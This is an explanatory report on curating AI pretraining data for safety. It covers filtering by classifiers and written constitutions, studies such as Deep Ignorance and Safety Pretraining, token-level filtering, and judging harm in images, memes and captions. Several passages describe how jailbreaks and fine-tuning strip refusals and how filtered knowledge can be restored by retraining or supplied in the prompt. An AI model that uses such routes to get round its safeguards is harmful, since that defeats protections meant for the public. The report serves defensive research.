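# Training-data curation beyond text: images, audio, video and source code

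## What is document-level curation, and what has it done for text models?

Document-level curation means deciding whether to keep, remove or give less weight to each whole item in an AI model's training data. Developers have long removed spam and duplicate pages to improve the quality of the data. As a safety method, curation relies on the idea that a model never trained on a piece of dangerous knowledge will be of little use to someone who wants it, however cleverly they ask. In most of the research so far, the items are documents, such as web pages or scientific papers, and the model is a language model of the kind used in chatbots.

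Developers build a text model in two stages. The first, pretraining, is long and expensive. The model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it, across hundreds of billions of tokens or many more, and picks up facts, skills and habits in the process. The second, fine-tuning, is a much shorter round of training on chosen examples. Much safety work happens at this stage, such as training the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. But people can often get around what fine-tuning adds. Users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past refusals. And when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set by training, anyone with a few graphics processors can fine-tune the refusals away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of retraining, or fewer, undo earlier protections. Curation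 acts on the data before pretraining begins.

### One filtering pass

Filtering is a form of curation that either keeps or removes each document. The developer first uses a model or a simpler program to give each document *d* a score *s(d)* for how harmful its content looks. A program that sorts documents into classes, here harmful and harmless, is called a classifier, and its score usually runs from 0 to 1. The developer then discards every document that scores above a chosen threshold *t* and pretrains a new model from scratch on the rest. Pretraining is the expensive step, but a developer who already has a trained model can't skip it, because deleting a document doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

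The judge needs a definition of harm, which may come from a list of suspicious words, a set of documents that experts have labelled, or a constitution, which is a written set of rules for which content is acceptable. In constitutional filtering, a model scores each training item against a constitution, and the developer removes the items that score above a threshold. This method is attractive because people can read, debate and change the rules.

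A judge's detection rate is the share of harmful documents it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless documents it wrongly flags. Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains a thousand harmful ones, and the judge has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 900 harmful documents and misses 100. It also flags 9,990 harmless ones, so about eleven in twelve of the documents the developer discards are harmless. Lowering the threshold for flagging a document catches more of the harmful ones but also discards more harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) treats it as inevitable that any filter will leave in some dangerous content or remove some useful data.

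Researchers often summarize a judge's performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision (the share of flagged documents that really are harmful). It runs from 0 to 1 and depends heavily on the proportion of harmful documents in the test set. The judge in the example above would score 0.94 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, but 0.15 on the million-document corpus, where harmful documents are rare. A high F1 on a balanced test set is therefore weak evidence that a judge will perform well on a real corpus.

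### Anthropic's experiment with weapons-related text

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried constitutional filtering on pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) aimed to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They began by comparing classifiers, two of which used a constitution, or set of written rules, in different ways. For the prompted constitutional classifier, they gave the rules to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large general model, and asked it to flag documents that violated them. For the fine-tuned constitutional classifier, they trained a far smaller model on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.

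The other methods for judging documents did not use written rules. One used a "canary" model that had specialised in weapons-related text. If the canary predicted a document much better than an ordinary model did, the document probably resembled that text. Another method used FastText, a classifier that needs very little compute and works from single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The method that needed the least compute measured how densely names from a list of dangerous agents and materials occurred in a document.

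The team had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had Claude write some. The harmless documents were answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. For the harmful ones, a version of Claude without refusal training answered questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge. The prompted constitutional classifier had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team scanned it with the small fine-tuned model, either alone or combined with the prompted classifier or the list of names.

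Then the team trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger initial pool so that both models saw the same number of examples; otherwise the filtered model might have done worse only because it had less training data. The two-step filter that added the prompted classifier failed, as accuracy on the dangerous questions rose slightly instead of falling. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones in the test, and that harm in this field may be too nuanced to specify in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier learns it from examples. The prompted classifier never filtered the corpus on its own, so the result is not conclusive evidence against it. It is still the experiment's most awkward finding for anyone who hopes to filter by written rules, because the classifier that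 applied the rules most directly had scored highest on the test.

The fine-tuned classifier alone did better. At the threshold the team reports, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each figure with a margin of 0.4 points. The questions have four options, so a model that guesses blindly gets 25%. The unfiltered model stood 8.7 points above chance, and filtering took away 2.9 of those points:

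(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

That is the "33% relative" reduction in Anthropic's summary. Measuring from chance is fair, since guessing alone would score 25%, but it makes a modest change sound large. The unfiltered model's score was not far above chance to begin with, and two thirds of that advantage remained after filtering. At the extremes of the error margins, the reduction could be anywhere from about 25% to 41%. Scores on harmless tests showed no significant drop at the same threshold. These tests covered prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and the chemistry and biology questions most likely to be affected by an overly broad filter. The team left open how much of the lost knowledge an attacker could restore by fine-tuning.

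### Deep Ignorance and the question of durability

O'Brien and colleagues took up that question in the same month. They came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and focused mainly on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. They targeted what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, biology that is fairly harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need.

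Their filter worked in two stages. First, a program checked every document against a blocklist of about 6,000 technical terms that a language model had extracted from relevant papers. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed with no further check. The rest went to ModernBERT-Large, a small text classifier that the team had fine-tuned on nearly 200,000 examples. Looking up strings takes almost no computation, and it meant the classifier only had to run on the remaining documents. Creating and running the whole pipeline took 0.83% of the computation used to train the model.

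The team chose to over-filter, setting the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so a document was discarded if the classifier gave it even about a 1% chance of being unsafe. This removed 4.96% of documents from the data for annealing, the last stage of pretraining, which uses more specialised and higher-quality text. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%. Using the blocklist alone, without a classifier to clear flagged documents, removed 9.36%.

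They then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a "cloze" version, in which the model rates each answer separately, without the other options in the prompt. With only the blocklist applied in the main training stage and both filter stages applied in annealing, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.0% on the multiple-choice questions and from 36.3% to 26.8%, close to chance, on the cloze version. The general MMLU score barely changed (44.9% to 44.8%). The stricter blocklist-only filter lowered the cloze score to 24.4%, with MMLU at 43.2%. In the accompanying blog post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the group says it was somewhat surprised that removing about a tenth of the data did so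 little damage, and concludes that filtering too little is the more common worry.

To test durability, the researchers fine-tuned the finished models on the papers from which experts had written the WMDP questions, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored below the unfiltered model. For comparison, the team tested circuit breaking, which leaves the knowledge in place and trains the finished model to scramble its own processing of a dangerous topic. That protection collapsed after a little fine-tuning, even on ordinary Wikipedia text with no dangerous biology in it, whereas the same text did not increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge.

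O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection filtering gives. One of these attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so an attacker with some money could continue for longer. They place more hope in the scarcity of good material, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. EleutherAI uses the word "resistance" rather than "robustness" because nobody there expects a filtered model to withstand unlimited high-quality data.

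Someone can also give a filtered model the missing knowledge without fine-tuning, by putting it in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Without it, the filtered models did little better than chance. With it, they came close to the unfiltered model. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them, so a search tool or a document can supply what the training data lacked. The team argues that a person with such a search tool could use it without the model. Circuit breaking helped against this attack, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

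Later work has mostly strengthened the evidence that filtering has a real effect, but has complicated the explanation. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text as a harmless stand-in and found that the effect grew with model size. Their largest document-filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation, and filtering individual tokens had a much larger effect. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that actively suppresses a subject during pretraining. Relearning the subject then takes substantially more fine-tuning than it does after filtering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives reason to doubt that the missing information alone explains how slowly the Deep Ignorance models relearn, though the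 general finding that they relearn more slowly under the original attacks still stands.

### Filtering against rewriting

A developer who finds a harmful document can also rewrite it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared this with deletion. The team scored web documents from 0 (harmless) to 5 with two classifiers and used the higher score, to miss as little harmful content as possible. A language model then rewrote documents scored 1 to 3, adding context that explains what is wrong or sensitive about them. For example, a filter would delete the caption of an old postcard showing the lynching of Black men in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and why people did it. For documents scored 4 or 5, the team generated dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then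 turned such dialogues into short educational texts about the ethics involved.

Researchers trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different data mixtures. They fine-tuned the models for safety, then fine-tuned them again on school mathematics, a step that tends to weaken refusals. They then measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests a model complies with.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
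|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education texts | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model worse. Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it. But the safest subset is also narrower, and they acknowledge that training on it alone risks a loss of factual coverage, so inexperience may not be the only cause. Adding the rewritten documents brought the largest single improvement in the table, 10.2 points. The rate fell to 8.4% when they also marked unsafe passages with a special tag during pretraining and steered the model away from that tag as it generated text.

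This kind of rewriting keeps the facts and changes how they are framed. That suits the history of lynching, but not a laboratory protocol for making a virus spread more easily, where the facts themselves are dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues tried changing the facts too. They had Claude write false versions of the biothreat papers and mixed these into the training data. They found no convincing gain over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the models' scores on the real questions. They suspect that even wrong biology had made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

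### Three aims

Filtering produced lasting ignorance in one experiment and a less safe model in another. Much of this conflict goes away when we consider what each filter was for, and it helps to distinguish three aims.

Removing a capability means making the model unable to do something, such as answer questions about enhancing a pathogen. The natural way to measure this is a test of knowledge or skill, which Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues used. Removing a disposition means removing the model's tendency to behave in a certain way, such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues measured this tendency. A model can have the capability without the disposition or the reverse, since it may try to help with a weapon but lack the knowledge, or have the knowledge and refuse.

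O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering works better on capabilities because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, which can be removed. They suggest that rudeness or compliance needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any data. When they tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, the filtered variants did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than the unfiltered ones, which fits this explanation. It remains a hypothesis, drawn from experiments that differed in model size, subject and measure all at once. For other kinds of data, it predicts that filtering should work when a harmful ability depends on a few identifiable items, and work less well when the model can learn the behaviour from material found throughout the data.

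The remaining aim is to remove illegal or private material, such as images of child abuse or people's medical records. Holding or using such material is itself part of the wrong, so a filter succeeds if it removes the material, whatever the model can do afterwards. Developers already filter for this routinely. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a large open-weight language model, describes removing duplicates to limit memorisation, scrubbing sensitive personal information and filtering out sexual and other "not safe for work" content. Reflection plans to add filters for individual harms in future training runs. Filters for illegal or private material are not meant to limit scientific knowledge, and Beam has a lot of it. It scored 61% on a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, on which a score of 31% already beats the median expert.

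The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some undesired capabilities, but hard to do on large datasets because of cost, filtering errors and harm to data quality. The controlled experiments in this section that support that judgement all concern text. Their filters judge documents by their words, and the simplest only check for particular words. Photographs, recordings, videos and programs give a filter different features to assess, and a model may learn different things from them. In *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, Young (2026) proposes running constitutional filtering repeatedly over the same corpus, but restricts the proposal to text and acknowledges that multimodal data and code may need different approaches. The rest of this report examines which parts of the method carry over to those kinds of data and which need replacing.

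## What is the unit to keep or remove when the data are not plain text?

A text filter can assess one page or paper at a time, because each has a clear beginning and end and usually contains enough to judge it by. Other data are less neatly divided, so the developer has to decide how much of a podcast, a film or a software project counts as one item before scoring it. A small unit may leave out context needed to judge it, but removing a large one discards more harmless material.

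| Data | Smaller unit and the context it leaves out | Larger unit and the harmless material lost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Images | An image-caption pair leaves out the article that would show whether a war photograph is news or propaganda | A web page with its images in place: all the text and every other picture on the page |
| Sound | A segment of a few seconds leaves out the scene that makes a threat a line in a radio play | A whole track or episode: an hour of talk around one minute of abuse |
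| Video | A clip leaves out the warning before a dangerous stunt, or the injury after it | A whole video: all the ordinary footage around one bad shot |
| Source code | A function leaves out the program that calls it, and the same file-encrypting function can serve a backup tool or ransomware | A file or a whole repository (all the files of a project): hundreds of routine functions |

The unit a developer judges doesn't have to be the unit they remove. For example, they could evaluate a whole page and remove only one picture from it. This requires more computation than scoring the picture alone, but it takes the picture's context into account and keeps the rest of the page.

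Filtering pages that mix text and images also requires a filter that can score both together. CLIPScore, the usual tool for filtering image data, can't do this because it compares one picture with one short caption. It relies on CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, which are similar when a picture and a text match. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces UniFilter, which scores both caption pairs and pages with interleaved images. UniFilter is a small model that takes images and text as input and outputs a single score instead of predicting words. Its training examples paired real images with 80,000 captions and documents that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote at four levels of quality. A caption at level 0 has nothing to do with its picture, one at level 2 gets a single property wrong, and one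 at level 3 is accurate and detailed. UniFilter ran about as fast as CLIPScore on the same hardware. Models trained on the captions it selected averaged 31.3 on five tests of questions about images, against 30.4 for the best competing filter.

These scores measure quality, so a developer can't use them to find harm. The top level for a page requires rich detail and images that add information to the text, and a clearly illustrated bomb-making guide would qualify. The team also screened the synthetic text for safety problems, so UniFilter had no harmful writing to learn from. The design might still work for safety if it were trained on harm labels, but Wang and colleagues did not try this.

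### When the image and the caption disagree

A single harm label on an image-caption pair doesn't show whether the picture, the caption or both are harmful. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *ShieldCLIP*. They retrain a finished CLIP model, rather than filter a corpus, so that it represents harmful pictures and texts as if they were similar harmless ones. This requires examples of harmful pairs. For an earlier dataset, a language model rewrote harmless captions to describe harmful concepts, and an image generator illustrated the results. The researchers then labelled every generated picture and caption unsafe. But a caption about fraud may produce an ordinary office scene, and a harmless caption about an operating room may produce a disturbing picture.

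For their new dataset of 195,000 generated pairs, they labelled the two parts separately. A language model judged the captions. Two image classifiers judged the pictures, and a picture counted as unsafe if either one flagged it. All four possible cases turned up:

| | Safe caption | Unsafe caption |
|---|---|---|
| Safe image | 8.8% | 30.5% |
| Unsafe image | 8.4% | 52.3% |

The old rule would have mislabelled at least one part of 47.7% of these pairs. That figure is weak evidence about the web, since the team set out to generate harmful material. When people checked 1,000 pairs, they agreed with 86% of the caption labels and 81% of the image labels, so some of the pairs that look mixed probably have a wrong label.

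ShieldCLIP uses the labels to change only what is unsafe. If the caption is harmful and the picture is not, training changes CLIP's representation of the caption but not of the picture. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced harmful images for 38.1% of a set of risky prompts. With the retrained CLIP as its text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers, the rate fell to 3.5%. With the team's earlier method, which gave both parts of a pair the same label, the rate was 21.8%. The same two image classifiers labelled the training pictures and judged these results, which may make the new method look better than it is.

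A developer filtering a corpus could use the four cases in a similar way. If a harmless picture has a hateful caption, the developer can keep the picture and either delete the caption or have a model write a new one, much as Maini and colleagues rewrote web documents.

### When harmless parts make a harmful whole

The four-way scheme has no place for a pair whose picture and caption are each harmless but whose combination is not. Memes, pictures with a line of text laid over them, often work this way. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the caption "look how many people love you", which is kind over a photograph of a crowd but cruel over one of a lone tumbleweed. The caption and both photographs are harmless on their own, so the parts have the same labels in both memes even though the memes themselves have different labels. No rule can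 therefore work out the label of a pair from the labels of its parts.

Finer scores don't solve the problem if the filter simply adds them up. Suppose it gives each picture a score *a* and each caption a score *b*, and removes the pair if the sum is above a threshold *t*. Now change "love" to "hate" in the caption. Over the tumbleweed it becomes a harmless joke, and over the crowd it is cruel. To remove both cruel memes, the filter needs

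a(tumbleweed) + b(love) > t and a(crowd) + b(hate) > t

and to keep the two harmless ones, it needs

a(tumbleweed) + b(hate) ≤ t and a(crowd) + b(love) ≤ t.

The first line adds up to more than 2*t*, and the second to at most 2*t*. Both totals contain the same four scores, so no set of scores can satisfy all four conditions, and the judge has to look at the picture and the caption together.

Kiela and colleagues built a dataset of 10,000 memes to test whether models could recognize hate that depends on the picture and caption together. For each hateful meme, annotators tried to find a replacement picture or caption that made it harmless. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) describes one such case, in which the caption contains the word "blast". The word suggests an explosion when the picture shows a man in traditional attire, which makes the meme a racist stereotype,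 but it means a good time when the picture shows friends dancing at a party. Half the memes in the test set were hateful, so guessing would score 50%. Trained annotators scored 84.7% and the best model 69.5%. A model given only the captions scored 62.8%, and models given only the pictures did little better than guessing.

Newer models have had trouble with the same kind of case. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) collected pairs of images and texts that each pass ordinary content rules but together may lead a model to a harmful answer. In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) had annotators label the image, the text and the combination separately for 8,187 pairs. One pair combines a picture of a rooftop with the text "I've always wondered what falling feels like". The models they tested classified about 90% of pairs correctly when the image, the text and the combination were all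 unsafe, but 20% to 55% when a safe image and a safe text made an unsafe combination. In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had classified both the image and the text correctly.

The most recent models may be much better at this. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examined MSSBench, a benchmark that pairs the same question with a safe scene and a dangerous one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.4% on its chat questions. High scores may partly reflect image size, because the unsafe photographs tend to be larger. A rule that looks only at size scores 82.3%, which matches or beats six of the seven commercial models tested. But Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% on a corrected subset where the size rule performs at chance.

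A developer can't easily run a model of that class over hundreds of millions of pairs, and the smaller models did worse. Barrios and Barrios also tested fourteen open models with between 0.5 and 9.7 billion parameters. The best reached 74.9% on the same questions, averaging its accuracy on safe and unsafe scenes, and the smallest was close to chance. For many of them, the probability of "unsafe" distinguished the scenes better than the final label did. Asked about camera settings for photographing trains, one model gave an 8.5% probability of "unsafe" when the photographer was overlooking a rail yard and 26.9% when the photographer was standing on the track. It labelled both scenes safe because both figures were below 50%, but a 20% threshold would have separated them. For the two models that ranked these scenes best, however, one shared threshold would have closed only about a third to a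 half of the gap between ranking scenes correctly and labelling them correctly. None of the fourteen had extra training for the task, and a small judge trained on examples of joint harm might do better.

Such a judge would need better test data than some benchmarks provide. HoliSafe sorts its examples into five classes, which *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) lists: everything is safe, only the combination is unsafe, only the image is unsafe, only the text is unsafe, or both the image and the text are unsafe. Barrios and Barrios found that models could rank HoliSafe's pairs by risk about as well without the images as with them. A judge could therefore score well on HoliSafe and still miss the tumbleweed meme.

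HoliSafe also has no class for a safe whole with an unsafe part, a case that *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) tests deliberately. Palaskar and colleagues allow a safe pair to contain an unsafe image, but not clearly unsafe text. This makes sense for their benchmark, where the text is a user's query, since no picture makes a request for poison harmless. Training captions are different because they often describe or quote something. A racist slogan can be an accurate caption for a photograph of a poster in a museum. A filter that removes every pair with an unsafe part would delete the museum photograph and keep the tumbleweed meme. Palaskar and colleagues also saw models treat educational pairs as harmful because one part looked unsafe.

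One remedy is to ask the judge to score the image, the text and their combination separately. *SafeGRPO* (2025), which describes a method for training safer vision-language models, includes a prompt that asks a model for these three scores, from 0 to 10, and its confidence in each. A corpus filter could use the combined score to decide whether a pair needs attention, then use the other two to decide what to delete. None of these benchmarks shows how often joint harm occurs in a real training corpus, so it's hard to say how much the extra scoring would help.

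### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Curators can remove less than a whole item, for example by deleting only the caption of a pair. Rathi and Radford remove much smaller units from text, down to individual tokens. They wanted to remove medical knowledge, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge, without damaging knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology.

Pretraining works by reducing a measure of the model's prediction error, called the loss. Token filtering puts a switch *m* on each token's contribution:

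loss = − Σ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The switch is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others, so the model isn't trained to predict medical words. Rathi and Radford tried two versions. In loss masking, the medical words stay in the text, and the model can still use them to predict later words. Removal also replaces each medical word with a placeholder, which hides the word completely but leaves gaps in the sentence.

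To find the medical tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can describe. They marked tokens that strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the marks to neighbouring words so that all of "insert the catheter" would count, not just "catheter". Running this over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the results to train a small classifier. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, but the filter removes only the token itself.

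Token filtering discards less useful text because documents often mix subjects. One of Rathi and Radford's sample texts is about growing plants without soil and briefly mentions *E. coli* and salmonella. A document filter has to discard the farming or keep the medicine, whereas a token filter can remove only the medicine. Models can also learn from small fragments. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, picked up some French from phrases quoted in them. In their experiments on models of 521 million parameters, they varied how much each filter removed. When both filters had worsened medical prediction by the same amount, the token-filtered model was better at predicting biology text.

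The gap between token removal and document filtering was largest in the biggest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. After token removal, a model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about a thirtieth after document filtering. These figures don't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to restore the lost ability, so the researchers also fine-tuned the models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one. This took about 13 times as much text after token removal as after an unlearning method applied at the end of training, a much smaller advantage than the 7,000-fold difference in computation. Token filtering also slightly lowered scores on biology questions. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter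 misses.

### Blurring, muting and cutting

These experiments covered only text. In other media, the nearest equivalents to removing a token are blurring part of a picture, muting a stretch of sound, cutting a shot from a video and deleting a function from a program. Finding the right part may be feasible. Rathi and Radford compare their labelling problem to image segmentation, which marks the pixels that belong to each object, and suspect that segmentation methods could help label tokens. They also found that a token classifier trained on labels for whole documents or sentences was only slightly worse than one trained on labels for single tokens. If the same holds for pictures, people may not need to outline every harmful region by hand.

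The edit itself is harder to get right, because a model can learn from what the edit leaves behind. When Rathi and Radford put a placeholder in the text, they also switched off the loss for it, so the model never learned to write placeholders. Blurring part of a picture hides the content but leaves the loss on, so an image generator trained on blurred pictures will learn to draw blurs. Many image generators compute their loss across the whole picture, so a developer could switch it off for the blurred region. That wouldn't work for CLIP, because its training compares whole pictures with whole captions.

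Other clues survive outside the edited part. A blurred object keeps its outline and surroundings, and often a caption that names it. The other speaker's reply to a muted sentence is still audible. A video with one shot missing may still show the preparations and the result, and its soundtrack may continue across the cut. Deleting a function leaves its name wherever the program calls it, along with any tests and documentation that describe what it should do. A model that programs well could probably write the missing function from these. The deletion also breaks the program, which makes it a worse example of ordinary code. Loss masking can be applied to code tokens too and would avoid breaking the program, but the model would still read the function as context.

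A visible trace of removal may sometimes be useful. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The models trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily separate words it has been trained on from words it hasn't. A consistent mark over removed parts of images might give an image model a similar signal, though that is a guess.

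All these edits work only when the harm is in a specific part of the image or text. In the tumbleweed meme, the harm comes from the combination, so there is nothing to blur in the picture and no word to delete from the caption. The developer can only separate the two, after which each is harmless training data.

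## Can a written constitution be applied to images?

A constitution is written in words, so a filter needs some way to apply it to a photograph. Developers can turn the picture into text and run a text filter on the result. They can give the picture and the rules to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Or they can train a small image classifier to imitate decisions made under the rules, and run only that classifier on the corpus.

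These routes lose information at different points. Captioning discards parts of the picture before the filter applies any rule. A vision-language model receives the whole picture but may misinterpret it or the rule. A small classifier never receives the rules, only labels that a person or a model derived from them.

### Turning the picture into text

In the captioning approach, a developer first collects an image's alt text, the short description that a web page attaches to it. A captioning model then writes a fuller description, and a text-recognition program extracts any writing in the image. The developer combines these texts and scores the result against the constitution, just as they would score a web document. The rules and the judge can stay the same as for text, but a threshold chosen for whole web pages may not suit a twenty-word caption.

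Alt text alone is a poor basis for applying a written constitution to images. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 103.8 million image-text pairs built for training image generators. Most of the source images came with alt text that the paper calls noisy, and one source of 9.6 million photographs had no captions, so a filter that uses only alt text could not assess those photographs.

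Generated captions fill the gap, but captioners differ in what they include. One MONET example is a textbook diagram of a plant. Florence-2-Large's caption mentioned the flower, roots, stems and leaves, and said the poster contained text with more information about the plant's anatomy, but didn't include that text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite copied out most of the labels, including "petiole" and "axillary bud". If the diagram had shown how to assemble a bomb, a text filter would have received the topic from the short caption and the parts from the long one. Text recognition would recover the labels whichever captioner was used, but not how the parts connect.

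The developer could ask the captioner to look for whatever the constitution forbids, such as injuries, weapons or hateful symbols. This should produce more useful captions. But the captioner then has to decide what counts as an injury or a hateful symbol, so it is already doing much of the judging.

### Giving the picture and the rules to one model

A vision-language judge can assess an image directly, without a caption. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) trained a family of such judges to apply a written policy with nine categories, from hate to disasters. Each category lists what an image should not contain and what it can contain. For example, the weapons category forbids illegal weapons shown with intent to promote violence but allows weapons in a legal and safe setting. The model receives the policy and an image, then outputs a rating (safe or unsafe), a category and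 a short written reason.

The team started from an existing collection of morally charged photographs and added pictures from web searches until each category had at least 100. People labelled every image. On a test set of 824 examples, the larger LlavaGuard model, with 7 billion parameters, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe images) of 90.8%. The same model scored 60.8% before the safety training, and GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, scored 72.9%. LlavaGuard had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the same annotation effort. Its accuracy was 87.8% on images that annotators had placed near the line between safe and unsafe, compared with 93.9% on clear cases.

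A judge that follows rules should change its answer when the rules change. To test this, Helff and colleagues took unsafe images and added a statement to the policy that the violated category was now allowed, so that the right answer became "safe". They call the share of these cases a model gets right the policy exception rate, or PER, and combine it with balanced accuracy (Acc) in a single score:

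PES = 2 × PER × Acc / (PER + Acc)

LlavaGuard-7B scored 89.9, which implies a PER of about 89%, so the model usually stopped flagging an image when the relevant rule was removed from the policy. But a model can also get a high PER by calling nearly everything safe, because "safe" is always the right answer for an exception. Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, caught only 0.56% of the unsafe images, yet its combined score of 66.9 implies a PER of almost exactly 100%. The test also only loosens the policy, while a developer may need to add a rule.

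In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge model could apply categories added after training. They trained their judge, also called SafeVision, on one set of harmful categories, then tested it on eight new ones, including bullying, gambling and cults. They gave it and the comparison models a definition of each new category and four examples described only in words. The 8-billion-parameter SafeVision did about as well as large general models and much better than LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3. The 2-billion-parameter version kept falling back on its training categories, however the researchers wrote the examples. This is a problem for corpus filtering, where developers want to use the smallest model possible.

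SafeVision's accuracy depends heavily on who made the test:

| Test set | SafeVision-8B | GPT-4o | LlavaGuard-34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionHarm-T (SafeVision team) | 92.0% | 83.4% | 72.7% |
| VisionHarm-C (SafeVision team) | 91.3% | 75.8% | 54.5% |
| UnsafeBench (other researchers) | 71.4% | 70.3% | 61.6% |
| LlavaGuard's dataset | 79.5% | 65.8% | 68.8% |

SafeVision beat GPT-4o by 15.5 points on VisionHarm-C and by 1.1 on UnsafeBench. VisionHarm-T probably makes the task look easier than it is. Its pictures come from LAION-400M, a large web collection, and the team kept a picture only if four vision-language models all agreed that it belonged in its category. Pictures that divide the models, which are the ones a judge is most likely to get wrong, never reached the test. (LlavaGuard's low score on its own dataset is not directly comparable with the 90.8% above, because Xu and colleagues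 tested a different version and used several categories instead of a plain safe-or-unsafe rating.)

SafeVision's training also changes the policy. After each round, GPT-4o examines the images that the judge got wrong and updates the policy if they show something it doesn't define. This may well make the definitions clearer, but people are supposed to control a constitution, and here a model rewrites it in response to another model's mistakes. Someone should at least read the final version before using it on a corpus.

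Two models given the same written policy can flag different images. Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard over ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs, and it rated about 20,000 (1.5%) unsafe. The base model, without LlavaGuard's training, rated 23,000 unsafe under the same policy, but it flagged only 22% of the images that LlavaGuard flagged. When people checked a sample of LlavaGuard's ratings on several datasets, they agreed with 88% of them. The training therefore seems to have helped, but a developer who publishes a constitution without naming the model that applies it leaves out much of what determines which images are removed.

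### Rewriting the rules so that a model can check them

LlavaGuard and SafeVision both needed special training. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from UniFilter's) instead uses ordinary vision-language models and changes the rules and how the models are asked about them. Its method, CLUE, first has a language model rate each rule's objectivity from 1 to 10 and rewrite any rule that scores below 9. One original rule, which scored 6, said that people in swimwear or underwear should not have their legs spread "in a suggestive way". The new version scores 9 and forbids an angle of more than 90 degrees, a limit users can change.

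A judge applied the original rule with 74% accuracy and the new one with 98%, but the team generated a separate set of 100 test images for each rule. The comparison therefore shows that the new rule is easier to apply, not that it identifies more of the images the original rule was meant to exclude. For example, a gymnast doing the splits in a swimsuit breaks the new 90-degree rule, but a suggestive pose with the knees together doesn't.

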